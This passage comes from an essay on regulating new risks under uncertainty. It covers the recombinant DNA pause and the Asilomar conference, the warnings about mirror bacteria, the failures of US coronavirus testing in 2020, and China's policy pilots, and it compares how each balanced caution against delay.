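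A national code written in 1866 would probably have been much worse. Lap seams were normal at the time, and it took decades of service to show how they cracked. The 1852 act had already required steamboat boilers to be made of wrought iron as good as iron made with charcoal, and steel later displaced wrought iron. But for half a century, most factory owners had no legal duty to carry out the yearly pressure test that Congress had imposed on passenger steamers. The test might have missed the crack at Brockton, but it would have found many weaker boilers, and writing that rule did not require another fifty years of experience.

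## Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

Boiler inspectors could pump cold water into a boiler to test its strength without risking an explosion. In the 1970s, molecular biologists wanted an equally safe way to learn about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. They paused the experiments that worried them most, agreed on precautions, and resumed most of the work within a year. In December 2024, another group of scientists concluded that nobody should make mirror bacteria, even with elaborate safeguards. These are hypothetical cells built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Both groups acted before anyone had been harmed, so they had no accident to learn from.

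### The pause of 1974

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, to bacterial genes. His student Janet Mertz mentioned the plan at a summer course, and one of her instructors, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli*, the bacterium most laboratories used to copy DNA, also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff would be safe, so he postponed the experiment.

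Laboratory habits gave him another reason for caution. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how casually many molecular biologists handled microbes. Many had only rudimentary training with dangerous ones, and they sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with a cotton plug between themselves and the liquid.

By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had inserted a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it kept working. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg for help. The following July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore et al., 1974) asked scientists worldwide to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to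 DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. *E. coli* exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so the new DNA might spread widely. The eleven signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to oversee experiments that would measure it.

The pause had no legal force, but Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, found no known violations. It placed little burden on scientists, since it covered only some experiments and a conference was due to review it within months. The signatories included Berg, Boyer and Cohen, who were giving up their own lead, so rivals had little reason to suspect them of using safety as a pretext to slow others down.

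### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

In February 1975, about 150 scientists, a few lawyers and 16 journalists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Most of the scientists agreed to resume the research under precautions. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the main principle, that containment should match the estimated risk of each experiment. The precautions would be strictest at first and change as people learned more. A few experiments would have to wait, including any that used toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

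The most useful idea at the meeting was biological containment, which meant breeding bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. Biologists could then study a possibly dangerous gene in a host that was unlikely to spread it, even if air filters or sealed rooms failed or someone made a mistake.

NIH adopted the Asilomar proposals as interim rules and issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the two scales on which NIH graded experiments:

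| Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|
| P1: standard laboratory practice | EK1: the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| P2: a few extra precautions, such as avoiding airborne droplets | EK2: K-12 weakened so that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside |
| P3: the whole laboratory kept at low air pressure, so that air leaks inwards | EK3: an EK2 strain whose safety scientists had checked by feeding it to animals |
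| P4: airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving | |

A calculation shows why NIH combined the scales. A dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so ten litres hold about 10¹³. If ten litres of an EK2 strain spilled, about 100,000 bacteria would survive. The method works only if those survivors die out or do little harm. The scientists at Asilomar had set a limit of ten litres for organisms making harmful products.

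This arrangement put a central authority in charge of precautions and left the choice of experiments to hundreds of laboratories. Each institution had its own biohazards committee, and NIH could withdraw grants from anyone who broke the rules. Companies that did not take NIH money followed the guidelines voluntarily, according to Cook-Deegan. Donald Fredrickson, who had become NIH director in 1975, preferred guidelines to regulations partly because he could revise guidelines more quickly. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency could not properly regulate the research it was paying for.

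### The citizens' review in Cambridge

On the day NIH released the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, warned that "a Frankenstein" might come out of it. Nobel prizewinners took opposite sides. After a second hearing, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium.

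The council also wanted a review board, and the city manager had to choose its members. He explained his choice in a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters and opponents because they would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also decided against a panel of scientists, because disagreement among scientists had created the council's problem and he doubted he could find experts who had not already made up their minds. So he appointed residents, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a nun connected with a local hospital.

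The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides much as a jury would, according to a 2026 article in Cambridge Day. Its members unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that Vellucci proposed a complete ban instead, but it failed. The council then passed the board's proposals by nine votes to none.

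Under the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), every P3 experiment had to use at least an EK2 strain. The city banned any experiment that NIH considered too dangerous for that combination of safeguards. Laboratories had to test their new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to find out whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. If NIH later lowered the containment level for an experiment, a city committee still had to approve the change.

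Eight other cities and two states also passed laws. The differences between these laws could have shown which precautions worked, but there were no accidents to compare. The Cambridge review was more useful, because it let people with nothing to gain from the research question those who did. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee today, thinks established rules later helped attract companies such as Biogen. He has an interest in saying so, and many firms would surely have wanted to be near Harvard and MIT anyway. But 130 biotech firms now hold permits in Cambridge, so the rules evidently did not drive the industry out.

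### The evidence and the failed bills

Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills between 1976 and 1979. One of the mildest, a House bill described in Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act*, would have filled a gap in the NIH system by applying the guidelines' safety requirements to private as well as public research for two years. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill went further and would have created a separate regulatory commission.

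Scientists worried about local rules as well as federal ones. NIH had drafted a bill mainly to override local restrictions, but the journalist Walter Sullivan reported fears that Congress would instead let states and cities impose stricter limits or ban the research. Under this approach, called floor preemption, the national rule is only a minimum.

Several of the people who had raised the alarm were changing their minds. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had helped to develop the weakened strains, wrote to the NIH director in April 1977 with evidence for relaxing the guidelines. K-12 came from a hospital patient in the 1920s, and after decades in laboratories it already survived poorly in human intestines. In June, infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to make K-12 cause an epidemic. A bacterium needs many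 traits working together to infect people and spread, and K-12 lacked most of them.

Cohen and Shing Chang also showed that bacteria could join pieces of foreign DNA inside living cells, without a scientist cutting and splicing them in a test tube. If such combinations were common in nature, bacteria had long been producing some of the ones that people feared laboratories would create. This was reassuring, though it did not prove that every combination a laboratory might make had a natural equivalent.

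Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH ran the most direct test. They inserted DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into weakened *E. coli*, and gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. Rowe and Martin had chosen polyoma because it was likely to produce a bad result, and they did the work in a P4 laboratory. They tested only one virus in one animal species, so their result was stronger evidence about the *E. coli* system than about genetic engineering in general.

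The scientists who reached these conclusions wanted to continue their research, which is a reason for some suspicion. But the Falmouth specialists knew more about infection than most of the molecular biologists at Asilomar, and outsiders could check the mouse experiment. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, 137 delegates signed a letter against the Kennedy bill at the 1977 meeting of the conference series that had raised the alarm in 1973. Kennedy withdrew his support for the bill in autumn 1977, and Congress never passed it or any of the others.

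In January 1979 NIH eased the containment rules for *E. coli* and gave researchers' institutions more responsibility for interpreting and enforcing them. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* notes that none of the *E. coli* experiments had produced harmful effects. A law passed in summer 1977 might have locked in rules based on the fears of 1974 just as the evidence for those fears was weakening, though Congress could have reduced that risk by including an expiry date, like the one in the House bill.

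### What the delay cost

The original pause lasted seven months and covered only some experiments. The guidelines then restricted much of the field for two and a half years, so they probably held back more research than the pause did.

At the University of California, San Francisco, Axel Ullrich cloned the rat insulin gene early in 1977, using a carrier called pBR322. NIH's advisory committee had approved the carrier, but the director had not yet certified it, and Ullrich apparently did not know the difference between approval and certification. He destroyed the bacteria in March and repeated the work with a certified carrier that was technically inferior and less safe. His laboratory announced the result in May, so he lost only weeks. Lawyers were still arguing about the episode in a patent case twenty years later.

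Work on human insulin ran into larger obstacles. Stephen Hall's *Invisible Frontiers* (1987) recounts how Walter Gilbert's Harvard team flew to a military laboratory at Porton Down in England because its experiment required P4 containment, the strictest level, and then found that it had cloned rat insulin by mistake. A rival group working with the new company Genentech avoided that requirement by building the human gene chemically, and had bacteria making insulin in 1978. The rules therefore pushed one group towards a different method and put the other at a disadvantage. Patients may have waited somewhat longer for new drugs, but nobody has a good estimate of the delay.

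Fredrickson estimated that the controversy took a third to a half of his working hours between 1976 and 1978. The scientists' caution also alarmed the people it was supposed to protect. Bob Neer, who later helped write Cambridge's rules for companies, recalled that residents saw it as an admission that the work was dangerous. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes Berg as reluctant to say whether he regretted speaking out.

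Berg and his colleagues could not have known in 1974 that most of the work could have continued with ordinary care. They learned this largely from the research they began while the precautions were in place. Cook-Deegan thought that scientists would have broken the rules more often if NIH had been less willing to change them. He counted two known violations of the guidelines, one in Ullrich's laboratory and a deliberate one by the physician Martin Cline. In 1980 Cline put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad, and he lost his post as head of department and several grants.

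### The people and dangers left out of Asilomar

The molecular biologists at Asilomar chose the questions as well as answering them. They asked how to do the experiments safely, and spent little time on whether society wanted the technology or who would own it. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) criticised leaving such decisions to experts. NIH opened its advisory committee's meetings to the public, and in 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, had the committee take on more lay members. Fredrickson feared that the lay members would not understand the science, but later admitted that they had helped to calm the dispute.

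Weapons were a more serious omission. The Asilomar summary discusses accidents in detail but doesn't mention people who might make dangerous organisms on purpose. This omission is part of what *Money and murder*, an essay on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society, calls in its title the dark side of the meeting. By the time of the meeting, the Soviet Union had begun a large secret programme to make more effective biological weapons through genetic engineering, including antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Making such bacteria was much like the first type of experiment that Berg's committee had asked everyone to postpone.

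Better containment in American universities could not have stopped Soviet weapons scientists. Public discussion of weapons might have made governments more watchful, but it might also have publicised the possibilities. Self-regulation worked at Asilomar for people who wanted to avoid accidents and needed each other's good opinion, which is poor evidence that it would restrain a state working in secret.

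### How mirror bacteria could cause harm

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids (Stanford University, 2024). Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms. These are useful in medicine because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down, so drugs made from them can last longer, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria*.

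The same property would be alarming in a living cell. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala compared the problem to a left glove that will not fit a right hand. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules. They also cut up proteins with enzymes and display the pieces to other immune cells. Many of these steps might fail against a mirror bacterium, which could harm people simply by growing inside them, even without a toxin or any special ability to attack them. Animals and plants rely on similar defences.

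Outside the body, viruses and microscopic predators limit the numbers of natural bacteria. Viruses that infect bacteria could not use a mirror cell to reproduce, and many predators might be unable to digest one. Mirror bacteria would also have trouble eating, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. But some nutrients have no handedness, and mirror bacteria should grow on these as fast as ordinary bacteria do. How much they would find to eat in soil, water and living tissue is one of the main uncertainties.

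*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid et al., 2024) appeared in *Science* with a technical report of almost 300 pages. Its 38 authors, including two Nobel laureates, recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders not support attempts, unless strong new evidence showed that the dangers were not extraordinary. They also encouraged research into the risks. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards mirror life. Those researchers were arguing against their own projects, which makes their judgment more credible but does not make it correct.

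Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet. The group thought it might take 10 to 30 years, and The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives an estimate of about half a billion dollars. If the warning is right, a mirror bacterium would be a black ball in Bostrom's urn that people noticed long before anyone could make one.

### Why biologists rejected containment the second time

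The Asilomar approach allowed for some escapes. If a few weakened *E. coli* reached a sewer, they would face competitors, viruses and predators, and would probably die out. A mirror bacterium that found enough to eat might have few enemies. If it doubled once a day, one cell would have about a million descendants after twenty days. Containment would then have to work every time in every laboratory, and each new laboratory would increase the danger for everyone.

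Scientists could weaken a mirror bacterium as they weakened K-12, for example by making it depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories. Adamala and colleagues opposed creating even a weakened one. A safeguard might fail through mutation or human error, and someone with the cell and enough skill could remove it deliberately. Others could also learn most of what they needed to make a hardier strain from the first harmless one.

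It would be very hard to recover from an escape. Doctors might be able to treat individual patients with drugs that work on mirror cells, but nobody could treat forests, insects and oceans this way. The technical report considers releasing mirror versions of the viruses that attack bacteria, but concludes, in a passage Hanks quotes, that this "would have little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible harms". By contrast, if the 1976 guidelines had proved too weak for some *E. coli* experiment, most of the likely accidents would have infected laboratory workers first, and other laboratories could have stopped doing similar experiments.

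Small tests were also much more informative for recombinant DNA than they are for mirror bacteria. Biologists could feed altered *E. coli* to mice and measure how many of the bacteria survived, and they already knew a great deal about natural *E. coli* and how it exchanges genes. Mirror bacteria have no such history, and one of the technical report's contributors told The Scientist that they "could never emerge by evolution". Scientists can expose immune cells to mirror proteins, which cannot reproduce, and grow ordinary bacteria on nutrients without handedness. These experiments can make the feared chain of events more or less plausible, but they cannot show how a population of mirror cells would behave across an ecosystem. The only complete test would be the release that everybody wants to prevent.

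Experts overestimated the danger of recombinant DNA in 1974, and they could be overestimating the danger of mirror bacteria now. Michael Kay, a biochemist who signed the warning about mirror bacteria, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was too little information to estimate the risk definitively. But a mistaken ban on creating them would sacrifice little for now, because most of the expected medical benefits come from mirror molecules and do not require living mirror cells. By contrast, an indefinite ban on recombinant DNA would have deprived biology of one of its most valuable tools.

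### The argument since the warning

According to *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*, scientists planned meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore to examine the findings and discuss what to do. In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. After a biosafety workshop, Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025) framed the problem in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”* as one of relations between science and society, a subject the scientists at Asilomar had mostly avoided.

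Few scientists have defended building a mirror bacterium soon. They disagree more sharply over how close research should come to one. Cells make proteins with molecular machines called ribosomes, and a mirror-image ribosome could make long-lasting drugs much more cheaply than chemists can. Building one would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that fears about mirror organisms should not halt research on mirror molecules.

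If researchers may do everything except assemble the final mirror cell, each step they complete will reduce the half a billion dollars now needed to create one. A norm that holds among a few well-funded laboratories would then have to hold among many more, including some that work in secret. There is a good case for stopping earlier, before the steps that mainly help with building a cell, while leaving chemists free to make individual mirror molecules. The mirror ribosome is hard to classify because it would help with both making these molecules and building a cell.

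## Coronavirus tests in the United States, 2020

When a new coronavirus reached the United States in January 2020, officials had only weeks to provide a test, whereas the biologists who warned about mirror bacteria expected to have ten years or more to act. Within two months, officials made two opposite mistakes. For most of February, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medical products may be sold, had authorised only one test, and most of the laboratories that received it could not get it to work. In March, the FDA let companies sell antibody tests that the government had not checked, and many were poor.

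### One test for the whole country

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, usually makes the first American test for a new disease because it is often the first to obtain samples. It sends kits to state and local public health laboratories, and companies later make tests for everybody else. Hospital and university laboratories ordinarily use tests of their own design without asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission. But after the health secretary declared on 4 February that the emergency justified special authorisations, the FDA expected these laboratories to apply for one too.

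The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the auditors of the Department of Health and Human Services, gives most of the dates:

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 February | The FDA authorises the CDC's test, a day after receiving the full application |
| 5 February | The CDC begins sending out kits |
| 10 February | The CDC tells the FDA that ten laboratories have reported a fault. Two days later the number is 26 |
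| 21 February | The FDA learns that only seven public health laboratories are using the test |
| 24 February | The laboratories' association asks the FDA to let some members use their own tests |
| 26 February | The FDA lets laboratories leave out the part of the kit that gives most trouble |
| 28 February | By this date the CDC has distributed a working kit |
| 29 February | The FDA lets qualified laboratories use their own tests before it has reviewed them |

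The laboratories found the fault within days because each had to check the kit before using it on patients. The FDA took much longer to learn of the resulting shortage because it dealt with the makers of tests rather than the laboratories using them. It assumed that dozens of laboratories were testing until it saw press reports that they were not. As late as 21 February, the CDC assured the FDA that seven laboratories and its own facilities in Atlanta were meeting the country's needs. Knowledge of the shortage was the kind of local knowledge that Hayek thought central planners would lack, although officials could have obtained it with a few phone calls.

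Few Americans got a test in those weeks. Robinson Meyer and Alexis Madrigal of *The Atlantic* contacted each state, and by 6 March they had confirmed that only 1,895 people had been tested. An epidemic that doubles every five days grows about fourteenfold in nineteen days, the time between the first complaints and the change of policy. Nobody can say how much the spread would have slowed with more testing, but the harm from the delay fell on the people who caught the virus, who had no part in the decisions that caused the delay.

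### Why the kit failed

The CDC's test was designed to detect three stretches of viral genetic material, called N1, N2 and N3. For each, the kit contained two primers (short pieces of DNA that mark the stretch to copy) and a probe that gives off light as the copies multiply. Laboratories also run such tests on plain water, which should stay dark because it contains nothing to copy. With the new kits the water sometimes lit up, so laboratories could not trust a positive result.

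*Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus* (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), the CDC's own investigation, found a different cause for each of the two faulty parts. Synthetic viral DNA had contaminated N1, probably while the material was in a CDC laboratory for quality checks. N3 had a design flaw. Its probe and one of its primers tended to stick together, and the reaction copied the pair and gave off light even when no virus was present. In runs on water, N3 from the first batch gave a false signal 97 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent or less for N3 from other sources. Some of the first-batch kits were almost two years old when these runs were done, and the fault grew worse with age, so the rate in February 2020 may have been lower. This worsening may also explain why the CDC's early checks, on fresh material, missed the problem.

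An FDA official who visited the CDC's laboratories in February 2020 concluded that the test's design was sound and that contamination explained all the failures. Contamination did explain the problem with N1, but not the one with N3, which kept failing in later batches. The test did not need N3. In *US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel*, Lu and colleagues (2020) compared results from 2,437 specimens with and without it, and the positive and negative results agreed completely. Laboratories that had trouble only with N3 could therefore have used the rest of the kit from the start, but they waited sixteen days after the first complaints for permission.

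The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) describes how the CDC sent out a faulty kit. The CDC assigned the kit's development to a research laboratory with two or three scientists, a budget of at most $300,000 a year and no written procedures for making test kits. The lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got roughly 13, some part-time. Outside companies could not supply imitation viral material for at least two weeks, so one CDC laboratory made both that material and the kit's ingredients, although the CDC would normally have kept the two apart. Staff worked from about four conflicting versions of the quality-control procedures, and the CDC shipped the kits before it had finished checking them.

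Any hurried laboratory could make these mistakes, and some in Europe had very similar problems. *Delayed Laboratory Response to COVID-19 Caused by Molecular Diagnostic Contamination* (Mögling, Meijer and colleagues, 2020) reports that 38 laboratories in 24 European countries could already test for the virus by 29 January, before the United States had authorised any test. Most followed the same few published test protocols. They all ordered the same ingredients at about the same time, and six suppliers delivered batches contaminated with synthetic viral DNA to fifteen laboratories in nine countries.

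A laboratory network circulated news of the error on 5 February, and European health authorities advised confirming positive results with a second target. Laboratories that had clean stock from an earlier order, or a partner that could help, had no delay. Six others reported delays of 2 to 14 days. The longest delays occurred where one central laboratory had to supply tests to the rest of its country, as in the United States but on a smaller scale. Having many laboratories did not prevent the error, because their choices were not independent, but it gave most of them an alternative when their tests failed.

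### Permission and the comparison with South Korea

The CDC had no legal monopoly on testing, and other laboratories could have applied for authorisation in early February. Many did not know this, and those that did had trouble meeting the requirements. They had to show that their tests worked on patient samples, and there were hardly any in the country. The FDA also required applications on paper until it began to accept email that month. One developer told the HHS auditors that the obstacles had kept it from applying before 29 February.

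South Korea is the usual example of a country that did better at testing. It and the United States both confirmed their first case on 20 January. A week later, Korean officials called in more than twenty medical companies, and a week after that they authorised the first company's test, according to a Reuters report that March. By mid-March South Korea had tested about 290,000 people and the United States about 60,000, although the United States has more than six times as many people.

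The comparison with Korea shows that companies could produce usable tests in early February, so the American shortage was not inevitable. But Korean officials organised the effort, and every test still needed authorisation, under an emergency procedure adopted after another coronavirus disease, MERS, killed 38 people there in 2015. Korea's success with several suppliers under one active regulator therefore doesn't show that governments should have left companies alone. The test totals also partly reflect demand, because Korea discovered a large outbreak in late February and had more reason to test. Kits were not the only bottleneck in America. Manufacturers released over 5 million tests under the CDC's authorisation in the second week of March alone, but laboratories were short of swabs and chemicals.

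### What the laboratories did with their freedom

Under the policy of 29 February, a qualified laboratory had to check its own test, notify the FDA and submit a full application within 15 business days. It could start testing patients in the meantime. Seven laboratories did so in the first week, and 245 had done so by 11 May. In mid-March the FDA also allowed states to oversee their own laboratories, and eight states and a territory chose to do so, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors.

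The extra tests came with more mistakes. Of the first seven laboratories, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three had problems with the test's design or with the evidence that it worked. When the FDA later analysed 125 applications from laboratories, it found such problems in 82. The two kinds of error that Sah and Stiglitz describe occurred within weeks of each other, first the rejection of good tests and then the acceptance of bad ones. But the figures are hard to interpret, because nobody counted the wrong results that patients received, and some of the problems may have been missing evidence rather than faulty tests. In early March, patients often had to choose between a test of uncertain quality and no test.

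Commercial manufacturers got a similar freedom on 16 March for tests that diagnose an infection, but few used it. Authorisation protected them from some lawsuits, and one developer told the HHS auditors that insurers would not pay for its test without authorisation. Private incentives therefore partly substituted for regulation, though only because insurers could rely on the FDA's judgment.

The FDA was slow to withdraw the exemption once the shortage had passed. By the end of September 2021, it had authorised more than 400 tests and sample collection devices, but it was still allowing the use of 370 tests whose applications it had not reviewed. Its officials told GAO that the risks had begun to outweigh the benefits, but they did not revise the policy until November. GAO found that the FDA had never worked out when such an exemption should begin or end.

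### The antibody tests

An antibody test checks the blood for signs of past exposure to the virus, but cannot reliably show whether someone is infected now. Shah and Shuren, in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, explained that the FDA had therefore considered these tests less risky than tests for the virus itself, and wanted researchers to have them early so they could estimate how many people had been infected. From 16 March, a company could sell an antibody test without any FDA review if it had checked the test itself, notified the FDA and labelled it properly. The FDA meant to restrict the tests' use to laboratories with suitable expertise.

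Within two weeks, 37 manufacturers had notified the FDA, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA leaders recount flaws 2020's open door policy for COVID-19 antibody tests*. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market. Some sellers falsely claimed FDA approval, or claimed that their tests could diagnose a current infection or be used at home. Two senior FDA officials later complained, in an article described by MedTech Dive, that public officials had added to the demand by suggesting that antibody tests could help to reopen the economy.

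Scientists in California ran some of the first independent checks of antibody tests. Whitman and colleagues (2020) tried a dozen of them on blood that hospitals had stored before the pandemic, so it could not contain antibodies to the new virus. False positives ranged from none with the best test to almost 16 per cent of samples with the worst.

The difference between a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and one of 16 per cent matters a great deal when few people have had the disease. Suppose 1,000 people, 50 of whom have been infected, take an antibody test that detects 90 per cent of past infections. The test correctly identifies 45 of the 50. If its false-positive rate is 1 per cent, it also wrongly reports antibodies in about 10 of the other 950 people, so fewer than one in five positive results is wrong. If the rate is 16 per cent, it wrongly reports antibodies in about 152, and more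 than three in four positive results are wrong. Some people with false positives might then take fewer precautions because they believed they were immune.

More competitors meant more bad tests, and competition could not remove them because buyers could not recognise them. Unlike a burst steam boiler, which was obvious to anyone nearby, a false positive looks exactly like a true one. Many infections cause few symptoms, so a healthy person who is told they once had the virus has no particular reason to doubt it. A manufacturer that spent months improving its test could not prove to ordinary buyers that it was better than a rival's that was already on sale.

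Expert buyers were in a better position. Shah and Shuren noted that several laboratories had tested commercial products themselves and used only those that suited their purpose. But each laboratory needed blood samples of known status, which were scarce. If fifty hospitals each checked ten products, they would carry out 500 evaluations and could still leave most products on the market untested.

### Measuring every test against the same samples

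In April the FDA arranged for the National Cancer Institute, a government research body, to check antibody tests against samples of known status. The HHS auditors quote an FDA official who believed this was the first time the American government had formally tested such products and used the results to regulate them. The FDA also published the results, so buyers could compare products.

On 4 May the FDA reversed its policy, which had lasted seven weeks. Manufacturers now had to either apply for authorisation within 10 business days or stop distributing their tests. The FDA also said how accurate it expected antibody tests to be. By then it had authorised only 12 antibody tests.

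By November the FDA had removed 167 antibody tests from its list of those that companies could keep selling. Some of these tests may have been accurate, because the FDA also removed tests when companies failed to apply. About two-thirds of the applications for tests that the National Cancer Institute had evaluated lacked adequate evidence of performance, which is a better indication of quality. Even this share may overstate the problem in the market as a whole, because the institute did not choose the tests at random.

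In 2021 Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, and Timothy Stenzel, his head of diagnostics, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the March policy "was flawed". They concluded that antibody tests should be authorised before they reach the market. That conclusion warrants caution, because regulators have an interest in it and because the requirement for prior authorisation had kept other laboratories waiting in February. *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps* (Oakes, 2021) reports their more useful proposal, that the government or a body it appoints should measure the performance of new tests centrally so that developers don't each have to search for samples.

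Under such an arrangement, many companies would still decide what to build and how, while one laboratory tested every product on the same samples and published the error rates. A small company could then show that its test was good. This could help newcomers most, because they struggled with the ordinary process. In the HHS auditors' survey, 20 of the 22 developers with experience of both emergency and ordinary FDA applications got their first coronavirus test authorised, compared with 64 of the 159 with no experience. The FDA took a step in this direction in late April 2020 with a shared authorisation, which antibody tests could join if they did well enough in the government's evaluation. It also sent standard material to the makers of tests for the virus itself, so that users could compare those tests.

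As with the Franklin Institute's boiler experiments, no single buyer would have paid for these measurements. Sellers could pay, but they would prefer to publish only good results.

Central measurement also has weaknesses. A modest set of samples can identify a very bad test but cannot rank the good ones. With 80 samples from people who were never infected, a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of people has less than a 2 per cent chance of getting every sample right (0.95⁸⁰). That chance rises to 20 per cent for a test that wrongly flags 2 per cent, and to 45 per cent for one that flags 1 per cent. A mistake in the samples would also distort the results for every product, much as one faulty kit stopped most public health laboratories from testing in February. Independent studies like the Californian one are a useful check, and they cost little compared with the market they protect.

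The larger problem in 2020 was that evaluation began after the tests were on sale. By 4 May the National Cancer Institute had sent the FDA results for 13 products, while more than 200 were under some form of FDA review. Shuren and Stenzel had already recommended, in an article excerpted in CLP's *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing*, that governments agree in advance on how to share patient samples when a new disease appears. Governments can prepare the agreements, staff and laboratory space beforehand, but not the samples, because evaluating an antibody test requires blood from people who have recovered. In the first weeks of an epidemic, somebody still has to decide whether to use tests that cannot yet be evaluated.

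## China's policy pilots and Britain's financial sandbox

Governments can take a middle course between the FDA's single authorised coronavirus test and its open market in antibody tests. They can allow an experiment in a few places or by a few firms, watch what happens, and then decide whether to extend it. Chinese ministries have tested policies this way since the 1980s, and Britain's financial regulator has done much the same with financial products since 2016. In both systems, local officials or firms work out the details, but a central authority decides which experiments go ahead and what to conclude from them.

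### From point to surface

China's policy pilots began in the 1940s, when the Communist Party could not carry out land reform everywhere at once, so it went region by region and revised the policy along the way. Deng Xiaoping and Chen Yun later made such trials a standard step in economic reform. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, describe the usual sequence. A ministry publishes general guidelines, then picks provinces or asks for volunteers. The provinces usually pass the task to particular cities or counties, which write their own plans. If the ministry likes the results, it adds more sites, holds some up as "demonstration zones", and finally issues a national policy. Officials call this going "from point to surface". A disappointing pilot usually just stops spreading, and the ministry seldom cancels it openly.

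The political scientist Heilmann gave the practice its English name in *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (2008). He defined it as a process that "legitimizes local initiative while maintaining ultimate hierarchical control". Central backing lowers the risk for local officials who try something controversial. The Tokyo Foundation's *Made in China 2025 and the Role of Policy Experimentation* (2023) retells one of his examples, China's national bankruptcy law. Work on it started in 1983, when state enterprises were piling up debts. The central government set the goals and assessed progress, while local governments looked for workable methods. The resulting law came into force only in 2007.

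Heilmann did not think such pilots were efficient. Until the mid-1990s, repeated tinkering left the privileges of state enterprises untouched, and he accepted that an economist might call it wasteful. But the trials got managers and officials used to new practices and weakened the opposition, so larger reforms were ready when the Asian financial crisis and China's entry into the World Trade Organization forced the government to act. A pilot can therefore persuade people even if it teaches them little about whether the policy works.

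### Ten years of carbon trading

China's carbon market went through the whole sequence. The government in such a market issues permits to emit carbon dioxide, and at the end of each cycle every firm must hand in enough permits to cover its emissions. A firm that can cut emissions cheaply does so and sells its spare permits.

In 2011 the central government announced that it would try carbon emissions trading in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Chongqing, Guangdong and Hubei. The first market opened in June 2013. The economist Zhang explains that the seven had considerable freedom over design and differed in which industries they included, how they distributed permits, how they steadied prices and how they enforced the rules. This gave the central government seven working designs to examine before choosing one.

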